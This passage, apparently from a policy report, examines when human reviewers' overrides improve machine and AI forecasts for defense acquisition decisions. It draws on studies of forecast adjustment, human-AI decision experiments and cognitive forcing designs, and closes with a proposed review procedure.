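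The professionals' disagreement was more useful to a decision authority than the models' unanimity. Last regards this disagreement as partly a bias of its own, since people with identical data should not differ so much. But a reviewer who sees a split of seven, 13 and 11 can tell that the case is difficult and that the choice of strategy needs a closer look. Seven identical recommendations give no such warning, and an office that used several models to check one another would have recorded the check as passed.

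An office can test whether the models' agreement is informative by changing the prompt. It could raise the independent estimate to 200 months, move that estimate to the top, or tell the models that they work for the independent cost office. If they all still answer 48 months, their agreement shows only that they disregard the independent estimate. If their answers move in sensible directions, their agreement on the original case deserves more weight, though they could still share a mistake that these changes don't expose.

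## When does a human override improve a forecast?

A reviewer would have had good reason to reject the models' 48-month schedule for the Joint Common Missile, because the same file contained an independent estimate of 72 to 144 months. But reviewers also reject forecasts that would have come true. Review raises accuracy only when reviewers correct more forecasts than they make worse, which is hard if the models are usually right.

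### The override condition

Consider forecasts with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a battery will reach TRL 6 by its deadline. Let *a* be the share of the machine's forecasts that are right. Let *d* be the share of wrong forecasts that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right forecasts that the reviewer overrides. An override turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes, so accuracy after review is

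*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*

Overrides can lower accuracy even when the reviewer is more than three times as likely to reject a wrong forecast as a right one. Suppose the machine is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer overrides half of its wrong forecasts and 15% of its right ones. Out of 100 forecasts, 20 are wrong and 80 are right, so the reviewer corrects 10 and spoils 12, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

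Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*f* shows that *d*/*f* must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). This minimum ratio rises steeply as the machine improves.

| Machine's accuracy | How many times larger than *f* must *d* be? | If the reviewer catches half the wrong forecasts, *f* must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 67% | 2 | 25% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |

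A reviewer who improved last year's model could therefore make this year's better model worse without changing their habits at all.

The condition is met exactly when more than half of the overrides turn out to be right. In the example, only 10 of the 22 were. An auditor could check this from a list of overrides and their outcomes, without estimating *d* or *f*.

The number of overrides is much less informative than which forecasts are overridden. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. The final decisions are all correct if people override only wrong recommendations, but just a third are correct if they override only right ones. An office that reports only that it overrode a third of its forecasts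 has therefore not shown whether the overrides improved them.

Researchers often measure similar quantities under other names. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI predictions that people switch to (close to 1 − *d*) and under-reliance as the share of correct predictions that they reject (close to *f*). Both measures count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so they can't directly replace 1 − *d* and *f* in the formula.

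The formula also assumes that *d* and *f* stay the same from case to case, that both kinds of error cost the same, and that an override reverses the answer. The last assumption does not fit a reviewer who lowers 70% to 50%. For probabilities, the Brier score gives a comparable rule. If the true chance is *r*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

(*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

so a change helps on average only if the new figure is closer to the true chance than the old one was. Lowering 70% to 50% helps if the true chance is below 60%. If it is 62%, the reviewer was right that the machine was too optimistic and still made the forecast worse.

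### When one kind of error costs more

Overrides that lower accuracy can still be worthwhile. Suppose the machine forecasts that each of 100 batteries will be ready on time, and 80 of them will be. Committing to a late battery loses $150 million, and turning down a good one forgoes a gain of $50 million. The reviewer with *d* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.15 rejects 10 of the 20 late batteries, which saves $1.5 billion, and 12 of the 80 on-time ones, which forgoes $600 million. Accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, but the department is $900 million better off.

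If *W* is the cost of accepting a wrong forecast and *R* the cost of overriding a right one, review pays when

(1 − *a*)*dW* > *afR*

Here *W* is three times *R*, so *d* only has to be 1.33 times *f* instead of four times. Overrides can also raise accuracy and still lose money. A reviewer who overrides half of the wrong forecasts and 10% of the right ones raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. But if turning down a good battery costs $200 million because a rival fields something better in the meantime, that reviewer saves $1.5 billion and loses $1.6 billion.

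The cost of an error justifies caution in setting the threshold for committing, but not in the forecast itself. A reviewer who believes the battery has a 70% chance of being ready on time should report 70%, even if a late battery would be expensive. If the reviewer lowers the forecast to 50%, the decision authority may compare it with a threshold that already allows for the expense, and so count the expense twice.

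### Managers' changes to demand forecasts

The most detailed record of overrides comes from companies that forecast sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In each company, software produced a statistical forecast of product demand, which managers could then change. Their changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

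*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the project, describes how the four companies adjusted their forecasts. Three manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products, forecast a month ahead and changed between 61% and 92% of the statistical forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, forecast a week ahead and changed 8% of forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. A committee from departments such as marketing, sales and production usually agreed on the final figure. The software kept the original forecast, so the researchers could compare both the original and final forecasts with actual sales.

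| Managers' change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

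The retailer's upward changes doubled the error. About half of them were in the wrong direction, so an increase of any size would have made the forecast worse. The manufacturers' upward changes improved the typical forecast but increased the average error, because a few of them were disastrous. Even an increase in the right direction can make a forecast worse if it is too large. For example, if the software forecasts 100 sales, the manager raises that to 130 and the company sells 110, the error doubles from 10 to 20.

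Small changes were less reliable than large ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 55% of the smaller half went in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. For the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. Fildes and his co-authors suggest that managers make large changes when they have firm news, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they are less sure. The researchers also tested a rule that removed the smallest half of changes. It did not reliably improve accuracy, because most of the damage came from large upward mistakes, so the lower reliability of small changes is not enough reason for an office to ban them.

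Three features of the companies limit what an acquisition office can conclude. First, the statistical forecasts were often poor. At the retailer, assuming that sales would equal those of the previous period was more accurate than using the software, yet managers still failed to improve on the software's forecasts when they revised them upward. Second, the retailer's managers confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, which probably explains much of their bias. Third, the managers learned the outcome within weeks, whereas a reviewer of the battery forecast waits years.

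The difference between upward and downward changes is the finding most likely to carry over to defense acquisition, since it matches the optimism that acquisition programs show. If it does, a program office that raises a machine's forecast from 40% to 60% deserves more suspicion than an outside reviewer who lowers one from 70% to 50%. This is an inference, because nobody in these companies was seeking approval for a weapon.

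### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

Demand planners worked with simple statistical software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers AI more generally. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a decision authority would.

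Each result is a Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A study that compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones can therefore show an improvement even when the office would have done better to leave the AI's answers unchanged.

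Relative skill mattered a great deal. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

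The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so people using it had to do about equally well in each to improve on its accuracy. They did worse than the AI alone on the hotel reviews but much better on the birds, where they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Those experiments used AI that is now old. The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself and covers only generative AI. As of October 2026, it had pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than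 in the 2024 analysis, but the two intervals overlap, so the evidence doesn't show that human-AI combinations have got worse.

The second figure is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak predictor of the result in any one use. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

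Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing each human-AI combination with whichever of the two turned out to be better. An acquisition office usually can't know in advance which that will be. On ordinary short-term questions, the best AI systems now match skilled forecasters, so a typical reviewer with the same public information is probably less accurate than the AI, as the people judging hotel reviews were. For a ten-year battery forecast, no track record exists to show whether the human or the AI is better.

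### Trials with forecasters

Some experiments have tested people and machines on real forecasting questions. The largest grew out of the US intelligence community's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another IARPA program. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of SAGE, one of the competing systems, that ran from April to November 2019. The trial had 1,085 participants and 398 questions, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi in a given month. Questions stayed open for 87 days on average.

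The team randomly assigned 547 people to one of three versions of SAGE. One version offered charts of past data, another added a statistical model's forecast, and the third let people adjust the model. For each question, SAGE combined the human and machine forecasts into one. A separate control group of 538 used a different platform with neither charts nor model forecasts.

SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control forecast's 0.3398. These scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. SAGE could use the control group's forecasts as well as its own participants', which gave it about twice as many people. The SAGE team attributed 31% of the gain to a better way of combining human forecasts, another 66% to adding SAGE's participants, and the remaining 3% to including machine forecasts in the final combination.

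However, some of SAGE's participants had seen machine forecasts, which may have helped them. On the questions that the strongest model covered, combined forecasts from people who saw machine forecasts were 6% better than those from people who did not. Adding machine forecasts to the combination improved it by another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Seeing the model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones, which is consistent with the bird and hotel experiments.

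The team also had difficulty predicting which machine forecasts would fail. They looked for features of a question that would indicate whether people or the model would do better, but found no clear pattern. Late in the trial, they trained software to identify forecasts that were worse than spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers. It scored 0.69 on a common measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer deciding which forecasts to override faces much the same problem, usually with far fewer past cases to learn from.

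Language models have since replaced the statistical ones in such trials. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language-model assistant. One assistant had instructions to forecast like a superforecaster, and another to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. Both assistants made people 24–28% more accurate than the control group. Without one unusual question, the gain was 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

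The deliberately bad adviser helped a surprising amount. People may have ignored its numbers and used its facts, or just thought longer about the question. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), points out that the trial did not isolate the cause. The trial also compared assisted people with other people, so it doesn't show that a person improved on the assistant's own forecasts. The models of early 2024 were much weaker forecasters than today's, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. A current assistant would probably help a person more, but its own forecasts would also be harder for that person to improve.

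### Good and bad reasons to override

A reviewer can beat a more accurate machine on a particular forecast by having information the machine lacked. In the formal definition of human oversight in *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), the reviewer's decision to accept or reject the machine's prediction depends on that prediction, the input data, and *Z*, the expertise available only to the human. If *Z* is empty, the reviewer can improve on the machine only by reading the same data better.

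An override is most clearly justified when the reviewer has **private information** that the machine lacks. The reviewer may have seen a classified test in which the battery pack caught fire, or heard from a contracting officer that the supplier cannot pay its staff. Suppose that 20% of late projects have a supplier in serious financial trouble, compared with 4% of projects that finish on time. Such trouble is then five times as common among late projects. If the machine gives a project a 70% chance of finishing on time, the odds are 7 to 3 in favor. Learning that the supplier is in trouble changes them to 7 to 15, or a chance of about 32%. The reviewer should override the forecast, even if the machine is more accurate in general.

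The reviewer first has to check that the forecast doesn't already account for the information. If the software had already retrieved an article about the supplier's troubles, the 70% might reflect them, in which case lowering it to 32% would count the same news twice. The reviewer can check the input record to see whether the model had the article, and run the question again without it to estimate roughly how much it changed the forecast.

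A good model can become unreliable when the situation changes and new cases differ from those it learned from. Statisticians call this data shift, and Punzi and colleagues list it among the things human overseers should monitor. If a government bans exports of a mineral that the battery needs, a cost trend fitted to the previous 15 years will not reflect the ban until prices respond. But every program office can find some way its project is different, and planners use such differences to convince themselves that the record of past projects doesn't apply. A reviewer should be able to name the change, show that it came after the model's data ended, and explain how it would delay this battery.

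A reviewer does not have to be a good forecaster to notice that the model has misread the question. The model may, for example, have estimated the chance for a commercial car battery instead of a military pack, or for TRL 6 when the program needs TRL 8. Faulty data can also lead to a bad estimate. Benjamin and colleagues found that bad data were the main cause of poor machine forecasts in SAGE, partly because some sources revised their past figures. In these cases the reviewer should reject the model's estimate, but it is usually better to correct the question or the data and run the model again than to substitute a guess.

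**General unease** about a forecast is a much weaker reason to override it. In experiments that Fildes and his co-authors review, people changed statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random movements. In one experiment, they continued even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, adds that people remember rare large errors and can lose trust in a good system because of them, and that some forecasters make changes to justify their role.

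An engineer who has watched twenty battery programs fail may recognize trouble before being able to explain it, and requiring a written reason for every doubt would waste that experience. The engineer could investigate the doubt, for example by calling the supplier or asking for the raw test results, and change the forecast only if there is evidence of a problem. If there is none, the engineer can still record a separate estimate, such as 50%. If those estimates prove accurate over time, the office would have grounds to give them weight.

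### Overriding or averaging

Recording a separate estimate allows an office to average the two forecasts instead of choosing between them. If the machine gives 70% and the reviewer 50%, the average is 60%. In the earlier example, the machine was typically off by 15 percentage points and the reviewer by 20, with unrelated errors. The simple average would typically be off by

√(15² + 20²) / 2 = 12.5 points

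which is better than either forecast alone. Giving the machine its ideal weight of 0.64 would reduce the error only a little further, to 12 points. A reviewer who always overrode the machine would be off by 20.

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so it helps less when both forecasters make the same mistakes. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the simple average would be off by about 16.6 points, worse than the machine alone. In this example, the average beats the machine only when the correlation is below about 0.46. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* explains that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. A reviewer who has read only the supplier's briefing, which the model also retrieved, may therefore add very little.

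Some evidence from forecasting contests supports averaging. *AIA Forecaster* reports that a combination of its AI forecasts and the market consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone. SAGE's best method gave a machine forecast the weight of eight average people on questions with a clear data series, and four on other questions. Researchers are also trying to make AI errors differ from human errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts that tell a language model to predict whether people's forecasts are too high or too low and then adjust in the opposite direction.

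Fildes and his co-authors compared averaging with overriding on sales data set aside for testing. They gave the statistical forecast and the managers' figure equal weight in the average, and also tried weights learned from the companies' past changes to forecasts.

| Managers' change | Median error, statistical forecast | Median error, managers' forecast | Median error, halfway point | Median error, learned weights |
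|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

At the manufacturers, averaging the original and human-adjusted forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, although one company accounted for the improvement on downward changes. At the retailer, averaging reduced the error from bad upward changes but also lost some of the benefit of good downward ones. Weighting the two forecasts based on past results worked much better there, but it relied on thousands of past changes with known outcomes, which an acquisition office does not have.

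The managers had also seen the statistical forecast before choosing their own figure, so taking the halfway point only halved each change they made. The same could happen with the battery. If a reviewer who first thought 50% sees the machine's 70% and moves to 60%, averaging 60% and 70% gives 65%. The machine's forecast then gets three quarters of the weight instead of half. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) starts from the prediction a person makes before consulting the AI. It then compares the final decisions with the best possible combination of that prediction and the AI's.

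Averaging is a sensible default when the reviewer and the model have weighed similar evidence differently, but it works poorly when the reviewer has a decisive fact that the model lacks. Suppose the reviewer knows that the pack failed its classified test and puts the chance at 10%, while the model, without that result, puts it at 70%. The average is 40%, which nobody has a reason to believe. The reviewer should override the forecast, or add the test result to the model's inputs if the security rules allow it.

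### Overrides in real acquisition decisions

None of these studies measured how often officials override technology forecasts in real acquisition decisions, or whether their overrides are right. The sales data come from real decisions but concern demand only a week or a month ahead. The forecasting trials used real events, but no participant was deciding whether to approve a program. It is not known whether anyone has done such a study elsewhere, perhaps inside a ministry.

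Demand planners call the accuracy gained by changing a statistical forecast "forecast value added". In principle, an acquisition office could easily calculate the same figure for its reviewers. But Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, consider the subject too little studied even in companies, which have far more data than acquisition offices.

An acquisition office would struggle to collect enough cases to show that its overrides are right more than half the time. If the true share is 60%, it would need about 194 overrides with known outcomes, given the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of success as before. If reviewers override 22 in every 100 forecasts, as in the first example, the office would need about 880 forecasts, which would take 88 years at ten a year.

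The department would also lack many of the outcomes, because it may stop funding a battery after a reviewer overrides the forecast. A company, by contrast, finds out what customers bought whatever its manager forecast. The mistakes that officials can still see are the forecasts a reviewer accepted for batteries that then arrived late. Officials who learn from these mistakes will tend to conclude that reviewers should override more, even where reviewers already reject too many good forecasts.

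## Which review designs reduce over-reliance, and what do they cost?

Telling reviewers to override machine forecasts more often would do little good, because they would reject more correct forecasts as well as more wrong ones. Researchers have tested several review designs that are more targeted, mostly on volunteers doing short tasks, with mixed results.

### Estimating before seeing the machine's number

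One measure changes only the order of work by having reviewers record their own estimates before they see the model's. For example, a reviewer might study the file on a battery technology, write down an estimate of 50%, and then open the model's forecast of 70%. The model's forecast can't anchor the recorded estimate, and the office gets two separate figures to compare or average.

In the main test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) asked 199 adults in the United States to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a substitute. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. A third arrangement added a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance so that people think for themselves. In its three versions,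 people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | AI suggestion at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

A forcing step more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people without any AI still did much better on those questions. It made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people who saw its suggestion at once were correct about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for those with a forcing step. This five-point loss is only a rough inference, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*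 (2022) also reports that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions.

If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, the two effects cancel out for an AI that is right 79% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points.

The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is best. But answering first has practical advantages for long-range forecasts, because the office can later score the reviewer's own estimates and check how much the reviewer changed them after seeing the machine's forecast.

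Recording an estimate may also make reviewers more likely to trust a model's forecast when it is close to their own. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when the recommendations matched their own judgment. A reviewer who has written 75% may treat the model's 70% as confirmation, even if both figures came from the same supplier briefing.

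The main drawback is the extra time, since the reviewer has to do work that the machine was supposed to save. The measure also fails if the reviewer has already seen the machine's "year three" on a chart, so the analyst must keep that number out of the file until the reviewer has finished.

### Prompts that force reflection

Other forcing steps, which require the reviewer to answer a question before accepting the machine's output, have a weaker record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In a randomized trial, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*) gave some physicians a debiasing exercise. The physicians believed it worked, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

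The wording of the question reviewers are asked may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group was asked to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another was asked what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth had no prompt.

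People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work significantly less often than those given the "what if" prompt. But neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt, and using both prompts didn't help significantly either. After adjustment for differences between participants and between tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower accuracy than no prompt. The abstract's claim that this prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively is therefore a weak basis for a new rule. Participants also rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, so staff preference is a poor way for an office to choose a prompt.

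For the battery forecast, an office could ask reviewers, "Which assumption, if false, would change this forecast most?" A good answer might be that the supplier will stay solvent. The question takes minutes to answer, but a reviewer who sees it 40 times a month may start pasting in the same reply. Such prompts may also be least helpful to people who dislike effortful thinking. In the psychiatric study, they failed particularly among these people, but in the meal experiment, both people who dislike effortful thinking and those who enjoy it got better at identifying the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

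### Tools that question the reviewer or contest the forecast

A reviewer may accept a bad forecast because they never looked for contrary evidence, or because they found it and still deferred to the machine. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They discuss two tools that could help with both.

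A reflection machine generates questions about the forecasting model's output without giving its own answer. For the battery, the questions might be why the forecast is 70%, what else could explain the good cell test, and which facts the model may have missed. Each question could be adapted to the reviewer's previous answer, which would make the review harder to complete mechanically than a fixed form.

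A defeater is a built-in signal that gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater attacks the basis of the forecast, such as "the cost record covers only five years". A rebutting defeater offers evidence for a different conclusion, such as "eight of ten comparable projects finished late". Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias. A reviewer who trusts the model too much would have to weigh a specific contrary fact.

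Both proposals are plausible, but the article is philosophical and contains no experiment. One objection is that people could defer to the questioning tool too. The article's answer is that a tool that asks questions gives them less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because a reflection machine that always asks about the supplier and never about the factory could lead reviewers to overlook the factory. Defeaters also state facts, which may be wrong.

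Too many warnings can overload reviewers or become a formality. An office could limit each file to the two strongest reasons for doubt and have someone outside the program choose them. The language model that made the forecast could draft these reasons with little effort, but it might repeat the forecast's omissions.

### When explanations help

Showing reviewers the model's reasons, so that they can spot bad ones, may not reduce over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more. They also describe an experiment in which 84 students judged identical reasoning to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer. An explanation can therefore make a forecast more persuasive without making it easier to check.

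In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation did very badly when the AI was wrong. But every AI design in the experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show whether the suggestion alone would have done less harm.

More recent work suggests that the effort of checking affects over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* interprets such behavior as a trade-off in which people check the AI when the benefit justifies the effort.

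Two pages on electrochemistry would probably fail this test, because a reviewer might need days to verify them. A list of the three facts that most affected the forecast, each with a link to its source, could take an hour to check. Breaking the forecast into parts may also help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better able to check and steer an AI's data analysis when the AI presented it as steps and assumptions they could edit. The battery forecast might be split into the cell, the pack and the factory, each with its own probability.

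Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two studies, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting text. But *AI Watchdog* cites a test in which partial solutions worked better than no explanation but worse than complete solutions. A defense office also has reason to give the full explanation, because an auditor may need it later.

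### Ranges, past accuracy and early results

A display that gives only "70%" doesn't show how much the forecast depends on thin data. An office could add the likely range of completion dates and the results of earlier forecasts, which takes little work if the records exist. But stating the machine's confidence may not be enough. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than the plain explanation.

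The office should show past results as counts. Suppose 11 of the model's last 20 forecasts near 70% came true. That is 55%, but with so few forecasts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%. A reviewer who sees only "55% accurate" might reject a well-calibrated model.

Scoring early steps can add evidence before the outcome of the long forecast is known. Suppose 95% of battery projects that finish on time pass a cell test in the first year, compared with 50% of those that finish late. If the model's 70% forecast of on-time completion is right, the battery has about an 82% chance of passing the test. A pass should raise the on-time forecast to about 82%, and a failure should cut it to about 19%. The office can write down these figures before the test, which makes it harder for the program to dismiss a failure as a minor setback.

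The program may then concentrate on passing the test, perhaps with a hand-built cell that no factory could produce. An outside office should therefore choose the test and its conditions. The extra work is small if engineers already planned the test, but substantial if they have to build equipment for it.

### Planting errors to test the review

An office can measure whether reviewers notice faulty files without waiting years for outcomes. It would plant known errors in some practice forecasts and mix them with files that staff have checked carefully. A planted error might be a test result for a car battery instead of the military pack, or a model summary that omits the supplier's bankruptcy. The office would then calculate the share of faulty files that reviewers catch and the share of clean files that they reject. Ghosh and colleagues used this approach to measure both missed errors and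 false alarms.

Planting errors in files gives fast results, but not very precise ones for an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 27% to 73%. If the whole office catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. At half a day per file, reviewing 100 faulty files would take 50 working days, and the clean files would add more.

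Planting errors in forecast files tests whether reviewers notice defects, which is only part of forecasting skill. A reviewer could catch every planted error and still be poor at judging how long a new chemistry takes to mature. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more sound forecasts, so the office has to count false alarms as well as errors caught. To keep the practice files out of real decisions, someone outside the review should hold the list of planted errors and must remove those files before anything reaches the decision authority.

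### Training and an outside reviewer

Training could use the same practice files and the records of finished projects. A trainee would estimate the outcome, see the machine's forecast, decide what to do, and then learn what happened. The training should reward accepting good forecasts as much as rejecting bad ones, because the West Point cadets were better than the public only at resisting wrong advice.

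Experienced reviewers can still over-rely on recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. How people train may matter more than how long they have worked. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, two air-defense systems that can identify and engage targets automatically. Critics faulted Army training on Patriot for stressing rote drills over judgment. In 2003, Patriot crews misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Navy had several qualified sailors check each radar contact on AEGIS and taught them that equipment could fail.

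In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, misread it. The incident was not a controlled trial, and combat is a poor model for a program office. It does show that several people checking a system can still reject its correct output.

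Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards, with requalification when a system changes. In acquisition, that could mean a short retest whenever the office replaces its forecasting model, so the cost would grow with each replacement.

A second reviewer from outside the program has less to gain from a favorable forecast. The effect on accuracy depends on the rule for combining the two reviewers' decisions. In the earlier example, the machine forecasts that 100 batteries will be on time, and 80 are. Each reviewer rejects half of the 20 late batteries and 15% of the 80 on-time ones, and their mistakes are independent.

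| Rule | Late batteries rejected (of 20) | Good batteries rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 12 | 78% | $900 million |
| Either of two can override | 15 | About 22 | 73% | $1.14 billion |
| Both must agree to override | 5 | About 2 | 83% | $660 million |

The savings again assume that accepting a late battery loses $150 million and rejecting a good one forgoes $50 million. Requiring the two reviewers to agree gives the best accuracy, while letting either one override saves the most money. If both errors cost the same, requiring agreement would also save the most money. The reviewers would disagree on about 30 of the 100 batteries, and an office could seek more evidence in those cases. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers rely on the same briefing.

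### One possible procedure

The procedure below is a proposal based on this evidence, not an existing rule. The experiments tested only some of its parts. Recording estimates first has the most direct support, while the case for using an outside reviewer and contrary evidence rests mainly on reasoning. The procedure includes only one reflection prompt because combining two did not clearly help in the writing experiment.

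| Step | Who acts | What they do | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision authority | Sets the probability needed to commit, before seeing any forecast | The threshold and the assumed gains and losses |
| 2 | Analyst | Runs the model with several wordings and withholds the results | Model version, inputs and every answer |
| 3 | Program reviewer and outside reviewer | Estimate separately from the same evidence | Two first estimates, with reasons |
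| 4 | Analyst | Releases the machine's forecast with its range, past results and sources | The time of release |
| 5 | Outside reviewer | Adds up to two strong reasons to doubt the forecast | The contrary evidence |
| 6 | Both reviewers | Name the assumption that matters most, then accept or override | Two final estimates, with reasons |
| 7 | Decision authority | Commits, waits, funds a fallback or asks for evidence | The decision and its reason |
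| 8 | Outside office | Scores early tests and the final outcome | Scores for the machine and both reviewers |

Most of these entries belong in the decision record described earlier. The decision authority should not tell the reviewers the threshold, since a reviewer who knows that 67% is enough may be tempted to write 68%. An analyst without a stake in the program should run the model, because a program office could otherwise repeat the question until it got the answer it wanted.

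The analyst would escalate the file if the three final forecasts did not all fall on the same side of the threshold, if a reviewer's forecast differed from the machine's by 20 points or more, or if serious contrary evidence remained unresolved. The 20-point limit is arbitrary, and an office should adjust it after seeing how often the limit triggers escalation. Escalation would mean a meeting with the decision authority to identify what evidence could settle the disagreement.

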